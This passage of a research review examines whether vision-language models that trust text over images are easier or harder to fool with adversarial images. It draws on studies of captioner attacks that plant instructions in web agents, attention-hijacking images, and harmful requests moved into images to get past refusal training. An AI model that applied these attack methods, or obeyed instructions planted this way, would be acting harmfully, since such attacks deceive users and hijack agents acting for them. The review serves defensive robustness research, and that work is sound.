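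Cui and colleagues suggest that the visible attack corrupted the image so badly that these models ignored it and answered from the sentence. If so, the sentence replaced the image and did not help the models read it. The subtle attack may have been more harmful because the image still seemed to show something that could compete with the sentence.

LLaVA gained less, and its accuracy kept falling as the attack grew stronger. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because the models combine image and text differently. LLaVA feeds the image to the language model as separate tokens, whereas the other two use an intermediate module, which the researchers think lets text outweigh the image. But LLaVA also has a different vision encoder, so it was tested on different adversarial images, and either difference could explain the result.

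The sentence always pointed to the correct object, so the test measures how useful accurate text is, not whether the model can distinguish accurate text from inaccurate text. A model that copied any sentence would score just as high here and fail just as reliably if the sentence described the wrong object. In Deng and colleagues' test, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed true and false passages about equally often. Repeating the attack with false sentences, and testing the sentences without the image, would show how much of the 98.4% depends on the image.

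The same problem affects the result on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures. Even the most effective method of subtle attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy only from 71.6% to 68.8%, although the encoder could no longer match most of the pictures to their captions. Cui and colleagues note that the written question is often enough to find the answer.

Even when the text supplies no evidence, accuracy after an attack also depends on how closely the question matches the attacker's target. Cui and colleagues aimed their VQAv2 attacks at the main object in each image, and LLaVA lost the most accuracy on questions about that object and its properties. For one attacked photograph of a plane, it gave the wrong colour for the plane but could still answer whether the picture was taken at sunset.

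In practice, nobody knows the correct description in advance, so Cui and colleagues ask LLaVA a separate question about each candidate object, with that object's description in the prompt, and choose the object with the most confident answer. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, this raised accuracy under one of the subtle attacks from 10.3% to 58.5%. But it also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 28.1% to 90.6%, because LLaVA now chose among 20 objects instead of naming one freely. The share of accuracy that the attack removed is a fairer comparison. It fell from 63% to 35% on ImageNet, but only from 45% to 34% on COCO.

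### Later tests with accurate text

The closest later test is part of a study of web agents, AI systems that operate a browser for a user. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) simulated screenshots in which one picture was adversarial. They could not access the internals of the commercial models behind the agents, so they optimised the picture against four versions of CLIP. In some screenshots, other text correctly described the original picture.

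| Size of attacked picture / screenshot (pixels) | Success without the text | Success with the text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Accurate text lowered the attack's success rate in every case, by 7 to 23 percentage points, but never to zero. It cut the rate by about half for the smaller pictures and by between a sixth and a third for the larger ones. This supports Cui and colleagues' main finding, using a targeted attack and a more realistic layout. Wu and colleagues did not pair the attacked pictures with false descriptions either, so this test also can't distinguish careful weighing of image and text from a general tendency to follow text.

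Newer defences sometimes generate the text themselves. *PDA* (2026) describes a system that splits a possibly corrupted caption into separate claims, such as the main subject and the number of objects, uses a vision-language model to check each one against the image, and repairs those that don't match. These checks can expose inconsistencies, but unlike a supplied correct description, they depend on the attacked picture, so they aren't independent evidence of what the original picture showed.

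### Attackers who take the text into account

In the experiments by Cui and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the attacker optimised the image to fool an encoder before the helpful text was added. An attacker who knows the text and has access to the whole model could instead search for an image that fools the model despite the text.

Before today's vision-language models, engineers often used fusion networks, which process each input separately and then combine the results to choose a label. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked one of three inputs and left the other two intact. When the task was to recognise kitchen activities from video frames, motion and sound, attacking any one input reduced accuracy from 30.2% to zero.

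In another of their tasks, the network used video, sound and text to judge whether a speaker in a film review was positive or negative. An attack on the video alone reduced accuracy from 79.8% to 51.2%, about the level of guessing. A network that never received the video scored 73.4%, so the text and sound were enough to get most answers right. The standard network failed because it kept combining them with the attacked video.

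Yang and colleagues then trained an extra component to compare the inputs and exclude the one that disagreed with the others. Accuracy under the video attack rose to 69.9%, even though the attacker knew about the defence. This approach needs at least three inputs to work well, because with one image and one passage, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which source to reject.

Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, obtained a similar result with networks that classify memes as hateful or harmless. They optimised changes to the picture within a budget of 0.1 and left the meme's text unchanged. An attacker with full access to the networks that had learned their own image processing reversed 98% of the correct classifications. Random noise of the same size reversed 5% to 8%.

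These networks are much smaller than current vision-language models, and the meme classifiers were only about 60% accurate even before the attacks. Whether a meme is hateful also depends on how its words and picture combine, so the text alone doesn't determine the answer. The results suggest only that text which protects a model from a ready-made adversarial image may not protect it from an image optimised against that text.

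### When an attacked image becomes text

An attack can also reach the model through text. Some web agents use a captioner, a small model that describes each picture on the page, and pass its captions to the main model together with the screenshot. Wu and colleagues built 200 tasks on imitation shopping, classified-ad and forum sites to test the effects of attacking the captioner.

The attacker in these tasks is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can alter one picture of their own by up to 16/256 per pixel. The picture takes up less than 5% of the page. The attacker might want the agent to report the wrong colour for a product or add a particular item to the cart. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the main model, along with those for an attacker who can add text to a listing instead:

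| Attack | Captions carrying the attacker's message | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the listing | – | 40% |
| Altered picture, open captioner | 92% | 31% |
| Altered picture, GPT-4o writes the captions | 38% | 19% |
| Altered picture, no captions | – | 10% |

The attacker succeeded three times as often against an agent that used the open captioner as against one that used no captions. Because the captioner's internals are public, the attacker could calculate how to change the picture so that the captioner would output the chosen message. GPT-4o then received that message as text, along with a screenshot in which the picture still looked normal to a person.

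For GPT-4o, the main model, this is close to an ordinary image-text conflict. The attacker optimised the picture to deceive the captioner, so GPT-4o may have had little trouble reading it, and its errors came largely from following the false caption. A tendency to trust text over images would make an agent more vulnerable here, even though the attack started with an image. But some of the injected messages are instructions to the agent rather than descriptions of the product, so the 31% includes both cases where the agent believed a false description and cases where it obeyed a planted instruction.

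The main model made a large difference. GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier model, carried out the attacker's goal in 67% of cases under the captioner attack. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give less authority to instructions from untrusted sources.

Telling GPT-4o to prioritise the image when it conflicted with the text did not reduce the attacker's success. Deng and colleagues had also found that instructions to focus on one source barely changed a model's behaviour. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the success rate only to 27.5%.

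A more effective defence was to give GPT-4o each picture separately, ask it for its own caption and replace the supplied caption if the two disagreed. The attacker's success rate then fell to almost zero. Lai and Huang similarly found that GPT-5.1 did best when it described the picture before receiving the false sentence. But an attacker can also target GPT-4o's own captions. In the test above, 38% of them carried the attacker's message, and Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that attacks could succeed against this defence up to that often. The defence also requires an extra call to the model for every picture, and 70% of the pages in their tests had more than ten.

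Attacking the captioner works better on some agents than on others. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) compared Wu and colleagues' method with others on SeeAct, a different web agent, using the same perturbation budget for all pixel-based attacks. Wu and colleagues' method rarely made the agent select the attacker's item. A false caption is dangerous only if the agent relies on it to choose an action.

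### Which input is easier to break

Other studies alter the image and the text in turn to see which causes more errors. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) tests four recent open models on locating objects in pictures. Its method, MoST, uses an evolutionary search to find small changes to the image, the prompt or both that make the model fail. The changes include blur, fog and compression for images, and typing errors, synonyms and irrelevant additions for text.

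These are the failure rates on pictures of a single object, counting misplaced boxes, missing boxes and answers in an unreadable format:

| Model | Image changed | Text changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 20.8% | 100% | 84.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.1% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 84.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Changing only the image was never significantly more effective than changing only the text or changing both, on these pictures or on the three other types of scene. For Kimi-VL and InternVL3.5, the three approaches did not differ significantly, and most of Kimi-VL's failures were formatting errors. Changing both inputs usually required smaller edits to the text than changing the text alone.

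This doesn't mean that the models trust text more than images, because the prompt in this test only tells the model which object to find and contains no claim about the picture. If an edit such as replacing "elephant" with "ella font" left a model unable to tell what to look for, it would fail even if it took all its evidence from the image. The image changes were also ordinary kinds of damage, whereas Zini and colleagues' optimised changes almost always disrupted the descriptions of a model from the same Qwen family, although that model was older and had a different task.

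*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, an abstract from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, comes to the opposite conclusion about CLIP, which it tests as a classifier of hateful memes. It describes the image side as consistently weaker, but its scores don't support this. Before any attack, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.0. An iterative gradient attack lowered it to 62.34 through the image and 62.29 through the text. A simpler, one-step attack lowered it to 64.00 and 63.55. The abstract also reports that image attacks moved CLIP's internal vectors further, but this matters only if it changes more classifications.

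Evtimov and colleagues found a much clearer difference in the older meme classifiers: image attacks did more damage than text attacks, even though they describe these networks as heavily dependent on text. An attacker who had the training data but not the network reversed about 44% of correct classifications by altering the image, and 16% to 19% by altering the text. The text attacks could only make small edits such as typing errors, emojis and unusual characters, while the image attacks could adjust every pixel.

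These comparisons depend on how much researchers allow each input to change, and no common unit covers both a misspelled noun and a shift of 8/255 in every pixel. One possible standard is whether people can still do the task. Weissl and colleagues tested this with paid participants, who judged the altered pictures and prompts clear enough in 60% to 76% of assessments, depending on which model the changes were designed to fool. In the remaining cases, the changes may have removed information that people also need.

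## Whether a model's preference predicts its weakness to adversarial images

No published study appears to have tested the same vision-language models for both which source they follow when image and text conflict and how often optimised images mislead them. Preference studies use ordinary or visibly damaged images, and most attack studies include no text that the model could follow instead of the image. Two studies come close, but Weissl and colleagues' prompts never contradict the image, and Barua and colleagues fitted their modality weights only to data with ordinary damage. Claims that preference and weakness are linked therefore rest on argument, on evidence from other kinds of network, or on comparisons between studies that used different methods.

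### Three views of the link

One view is that trust in text protects a model from adversarial images. The main evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who restored much of the accuracy lost to an attack by adding one correct sentence. If the sentence helps because the model trusts it, models that trust text more should gain more from it.

Jain and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in their survey of attacks. They argue that a model which treats images as secondary evidence does not properly check them against the text, and that this makes it more susceptible to attacks through images. To show that models favor text, they cite Deng and colleagues' study of "blind faith in text". That study found that some models over-rely on text, but it altered no images, so it does not show that those models are easier to deceive with an adversarial image.

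The survey also describes an "asymmetric vulnerability", in which attacks on one modality do more damage because the model weights its inputs unequally or processes some of them less robustly. Its examples are jailbreaks delivered through images or video, which get a model to produce content its safety training should block. They show that models can be vulnerable to attacks through visual inputs, but the survey doesn't connect them to any measured modality preference.

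For a text-following model, one of these arguments implies that attackers should target the image, because the model neglects it, while the other implies that they should target the text, because it dominates the decision. "Uneven reliance" can predict which models are weak to adversarial images only if one also specifies which modality the model favours and which one the attacker controls.

A third view, that preference is too unstable to predict anything, holds for only some models. It would follow from Lee and colleagues' conclusion that preference is an artefact of the evaluation setup, but in their experiments LLaVA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the same preferences throughout.

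### Evidence from sound and video

The closest test of the link comes from Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, a different group from the one that attacked networks for recognising kitchen activities. They measured both reliance and resistance to attack, but on networks that classify video clips from their pictures and sound. Each network has one encoder per modality and a linear classifier that adds up the results. The correct label's lead over its closest rival is therefore a sum:

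lead = c₁ × m₁ + c₂ × m₂ + β

Here m is a modality's margin, which measures how clearly that modality separates the two labels. The factor c is the weight that the classifier gives to the margin, and β is a constant. Suppose an attacker alters only modality 1, and its margin can change by at most τ₁ per unit of change in the input. The smallest change that could reverse the answer then satisfies

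size of change ≥ (c₁ × m₁ + c₂ × m₂ + β) / (c₁ × τ₁).

The numerator is the same for every modality, so the modality with the larger c × τ has the weaker guarantee. A preference for a modality raises its c, and τ measures how fragile its processing is, so a preferred modality is a serious weakness when it is also fragile. The formula gives only a lower limit on the size of a successful attack. Attacks smaller than this limit are guaranteed to fail, but larger ones may not succeed.

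Yang and colleagues measured reliance by removing one modality and seeing how far accuracy fell. They then attacked each modality with a change of the same numerical size. These are the accuracies for four of their ten training methods on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of clips with sound:

| Training method | Unaltered | Sound removed | Pictures removed | Sound attacked | Pictures attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
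| Standard | 64.3% | 23.0% | 48.0% | 11.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4% | 43.0% | 48.3% | 15.7% | 65.6% |
| Adversarial training | 65.6% | 26.2% | 48.2% | 36.9% | 63.2% |
| The researchers' own method | 75.8% | 59.1% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 68.2% |

Within the standard network, reliance predicted which input was most vulnerable to attack. The network relied mostly on sound, and attacking the sound did by far the most damage. It even performed better with no sound than with attacked sound.

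Reliance on a modality predicts weakness less well across training methods. Gradient Blending, which balances how quickly a network learns from each modality, made the network much less dependent on sound but barely helped against the sound attack. Adversarial training left that dependence almost unchanged but more than tripled accuracy under the same attack, presumably by making the sound processing less fragile. Across all ten methods, networks that did better without sound also tended to do better when sound was attacked, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation falls to 0.57 without the three methods that the researchers designed to improve both.

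For vision-language models, these results suggest that a preference for images would make image attacks more effective, which fits the idea that trust in text protects a model. But the sound and pictures in these clips agree, so the experiment measures how much a model depends on each modality, not which one it follows when they conflict. The formula also assumes that the modalities stay separate until the final sum. Vision-language models are built on transformers, where Yang and colleagues note that this assumption fails because both inputs influence every token. In the transformer they tested, attacking the sound still did more damage than attacking the pictures.

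Other work supports treating fragility and preference as separate properties. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) applies equally strong disturbances to the internal features of each modality and finds that some modalities are more vulnerable than others. Disturbing features avoids comparing a changed pixel with a changed word, although a real attacker can usually change only the inputs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained version of CLIP spreads its attention more smoothly than the ordinary version but remains sensitive to distracting text. Adversarial training can apparently make a network more robust without removing its reliance on text.

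### How strong a false image has to be

The additive rule, which predicts a model's preference from the evidence in each source, allows a similar calculation for vision-language models. Suppose that a passage supports the correct answer with evidence strength e_T, and an attacked image supports a false answer with strength a. The model favours the false answer when the image's weighted evidence exceeds everything on the other side:

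b_V × a > b_T × e_T + prior

Dividing by the image's weight gives the strength that the attack needs:

a > (b_T / b_V) × e_T + prior / b_V

If the prior is neutral, the last term disappears. Let e_T be 4, so the passage alone would make the model favour the correct answer by odds of about 55 to 1. On photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a weight ratio (b_T/b_V) of 1.45, so the image needs a strength of more than 5.8. Qwen3.5-4B has a ratio of 0.56, so its threshold is only 2.3.

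Converted to probabilities, these thresholds are 99.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and about 90% for Qwen3.5-4B. To overcome the passage, an attacked image must make the model assign at least that probability to the false answer when the passage is absent. An image that on its own produced a probability of 95% in either model would therefore deceive Qwen3.5-4B despite the passage, but not Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On this account, an attack can succeed whatever the model's preference, but the preference determines how strong the attack must be.

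This is an inference from the rule, since nobody has fitted the weights to adversarial images. The table gives the threshold for each of the four small models that Barua and colleagues studied in most detail, again with e_T = 4 and a neutral prior:

| Model | Documents | Photographs | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
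| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The gap between the two upper and the two lower models appears on all three kinds of image, but the exact values are less certain. When the researchers fitted the weights to averages instead of individual items, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratios fell, which lowered its threshold to 5.1 on photographs and 4.4 on everyday scenes. Qwen3.5-4B's thresholds hardly changed. Changing the order of the image and passage might also change the weights, so a developer would need to measure them in the prompt layout that the attacker will face.

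Counting how often a model follows the text is a poor substitute for measuring the weights. Qwen3.5-4B often follows the text on everyday scenes because the passages are strong (4.77 on average). This puts the threshold for the image at 3.2, about twice the 1.65 that an ordinary picture supplies, so the strength of the passage gives the model some protection. Another model might follow the text just as often because it gets little evidence from ordinary photographs. That wouldn't raise its threshold, and an optimised image could still supply strong evidence.

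Thresholds are also measured in log-odds, while attackers work within a budget of pixel changes, so comparing models would require knowing how much false evidence a given change can create in each. Suppose an unaltered picture supports the correct answer with a strength of 2. An attacker then has to shift the evidence by 7.8 to deceive a model with a threshold of 5.8, and by 4.3 to deceive one with a threshold of 2.3. If each 1/255 of budget shifts the evidence by 1.5 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, the first is deceived at about 5/255 and the second at about 9/255, so the model that gives text more weight would be easier to deceive.

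These sensitivities are invented, but large differences are plausible. Malik and colleagues found that a more robust vision encoder raised LLaVA's accuracy from zero to 26% under their stronger attack, but they didn't measure which modality each version preferred.

### When the prompt contains only a question

A bare question gives no evidence for either answer, so e_T is zero. With a neutral prior, the threshold is also zero, whatever the model's weight ratio. This would explain how LLaVA can consistently follow passages in conflicts and still fail completely under Malik and colleagues' attack.

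Results from separate studies also suggest that a model's preference is a poor predictor of its weakness to adversarial images. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered images so that models would give a fixed reply to a question. A basic attack succeeded 69% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 93% on InternVL-2.5 and 27% on Qwen2.5-VL. In Zhang and colleagues' conflict test, LLaVA-1.5 strongly preferred text, while Qwen2.5-VL and a later version of InternVL leaned towards images. The two image-leaning families were thus the most and the least vulnerable to the basic attack, with the text-preferring model in between. Another attack changed the ranking, succeeding 99% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 94% on InternVL-2.5 and 86% on Qwen2.5-VL. Three models are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results don't show one.

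Even without a text passage, an adversarial image has to overcome the model's prior and the true evidence left in the picture. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the language model's prior protects unevenly against such attacks. They altered 200 photographs within a budget of 16/255 to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the caption "A coconut." The first stage of the attack targeted the vision encoder without any prompt. For 38 pictures, this stage worked well and the word "coconut" appeared in the model's own description. They classed 153 others as resistant because the first stage had not brought the loss low enough.

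They then used the logit lens to track how highly the model ranked "coconut" among the 152,064 tokens in its vocabulary. Where the image enters the language model, the attack had moved the word up by an average of 5,724 places in the susceptible pictures and 3,619 in the resistant ones. By the final layer, the word ranked 3,754 places higher than for the unaltered picture in the susceptible group, but 1,580 places lower in a sample of the resistant group. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts the encoder in every case, and that the language model then amplifies the false signal for some pictures and suppresses it for others.

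The result doesn't show that the prior caused the reversal. Only the pictures differed, so if a prior is what the model expects from the prompt alone, it was the same for every picture and can't explain why at least half of the trucks and trains were susceptible while none of the birds and beds were. The pictures may have differed in how much true evidence survived the attack. The encoder may also matter more than the researchers allow, because they defined the groups partly by how well the attack on the encoder had worked, and the initial shift was larger in the susceptible group.

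Another of the study's measurements looks unreliable. After the word "A", the rank of "coconut" was 3,488 for all 200 pictures, attacked or not. This more likely means that the pictures did not affect the measurement, though the study describes the rank as a constant of the architecture. The study also covers only one model and one target caption, and its internal evidence is correlational.

### Attacks that change the weights

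The threshold calculation assumes that an attack changes the image's evidence but not the modality weights. Wang and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this. During their basic attack, some attention heads in the middle layers shifted from the question towards the image. This shift persisted when the altered image still worked with a new question, but largely disappeared when it didn't.

To test whether the shift matters, they built an attack that encourages it directly. On InternVL-2.5, the success rate on questions unrelated to the image rose from 3.5% to 95.7%. The improved attack also needs full access to the model, so the result doesn't show what an outsider could do to a commercial system.

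Under the additive rule, such an adversarial image may both supply false evidence and increase the weight the model gives that evidence. If an attack lowered the weight ratio from 1.45 to 0.56, the evidence the attack needed would fall from 5.8 to 2.3, and a preference measured on ordinary pictures would overstate the model's protection. Pan and colleagues showed that redirecting the attention of 30 heads can change which source a model follows while both sources stay the same. However, the text in Wang and colleagues' experiments was a question rather than a passage with a competing answer, so nobody has yet shown an adversarial image overriding correct text in this way.

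An attacker who knows the whole prompt could also violate the rule's independence assumption, which is that the image's evidence is equally strong with or without the passage. By optimising the image together with the passage, the attacker could produce an image that has little effect alone but changes how the model uses that particular passage. Testing the image by itself would then miss most of the danger.

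The same dependence on the prompt can work against the attacker. Wang and colleagues' basic attack on InternVL-2.5 succeeded 93% of the time with the original question, 34% with similar questions and 3.5% with unrelated ones. The new questions contained no evidence about the picture, so the attack failed more often only because they differed from the prompt the attacker had prepared for. *PDA* applies this idea as a defence, paraphrasing the user's text without changing its meaning.

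A drop in attack success after adding text therefore does not by itself show that the model trusted the text. This objection applies less to Cui and colleagues' result because they optimised the images without using the prompt.

### What the attacker wants the model to say

How much it helps to trust text also depends on the attack's goal. An untargeted attack only has to remove the image's evidence for the true answer or spread the model's belief over many wrong ones. No single wrong answer then needs much support, so even a fairly weak correct passage may be enough for the model to answer correctly. A targeted attack concentrates its evidence on one wrong answer, and the passage helps only until that evidence outweighs it.

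The existing results fit this distinction. One correct sentence restored most of BLIP-2's accuracy under Cui and colleagues' untargeted attacks, while correct text only partly protected web agents from Wu and colleagues' targeted ones. But the two studies used very different models and tasks, so the aim of the attack may not explain the difference in results.

When there is no passage and an attack removes the true evidence from the image, the model answers from its prior. Greying out an unexpected object, for example, led models to report what their priors predicted. It is then much harder for the attacker to choose the model's answer, which fits the low success rates of Zini and colleagues' targeted attacks.

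A model that trusts text over images is vulnerable to false passages. An attacker who can plant one may not need a targeted image, because making the picture unreadable leaves the model to rely on the attacker's text. Even ordinary blur had this effect in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

Restrepo and colleagues show how closely the benefit and the risk are connected, in an experiment that involved no attacker. They asked models whether a chest X-ray was normal or abnormal and supplied the patient's written record with it. They then replaced either the X-ray or the record with one from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis:

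| Model | Original pair | X-ray replaced | Record replaced | X-ray alone | Record alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 18% | 67% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 82% | 17% | 68% | 83% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 72% | 28% | – | 81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were barely affected by a misleading X-ray, but they gained nothing from a correct one. A misleading record reversed about two thirds of their correct decisions. By these figures, GPT-5 would do better without any record if more than about a quarter of the records came from patients with the opposite diagnosis. The replacement X-rays were real, however, and an adversarially optimised image might supply stronger evidence than any real X-ray.

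Putting the attacker's aim together with the accompanying text gives a set of predictions about what happens when a model puts more weight on text:

| Text in the prompt | Untargeted image attack | Targeted image attack |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | No effect | No effect |
| Correct passage | Fewer errors, even if the passage is fairly weak | Fewer errors, unless the image's evidence exceeds the threshold |
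| False passage | More errors that match the passage | More errors if the passage supports the attacker's answer; otherwise the passage's error may replace it |

A single correlation between preference and attack success would average over these cases, so it could be positive, negative or close to zero depending on which prompts and attacks the researchers chose.

### Harmful requests shown as images

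Only Lee and colleagues compare a preference measure with a kind of attack in the same study. They took harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark, moved the full instruction into an image, and measured how much more often three models complied. Compliance rose by 7.0 percentage points on average, and it rose in 126 of 156 comparisons across different types of request and presentation. The increase was largest for LLaVA (9.3 points), followed by InternVL (7.9) and Qwen (3.7).

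This order matches the models' preferences when given one ConflictQA passage at a time. LLaVA favoured typed text, InternVL was close to neutral and Qwen leaned slightly towards the image. The match supports Jain and colleagues' concern about neglected modalities. It also counts against a simple version of the idea that trust in text protects a model, because a model that gave little weight to images should have been less likely to act on a request shown in an image.

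Still, three models would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The task also differs from deceiving a model with an adversarial image, since nobody optimised the pixels and the image did not contradict any text. Developers may have used mainly typed requests to train the models to refuse, and that training may carry over to images less well in LLaVA than in Qwen. LLaVA could then show the largest increase even if its preference for text did not contribute.
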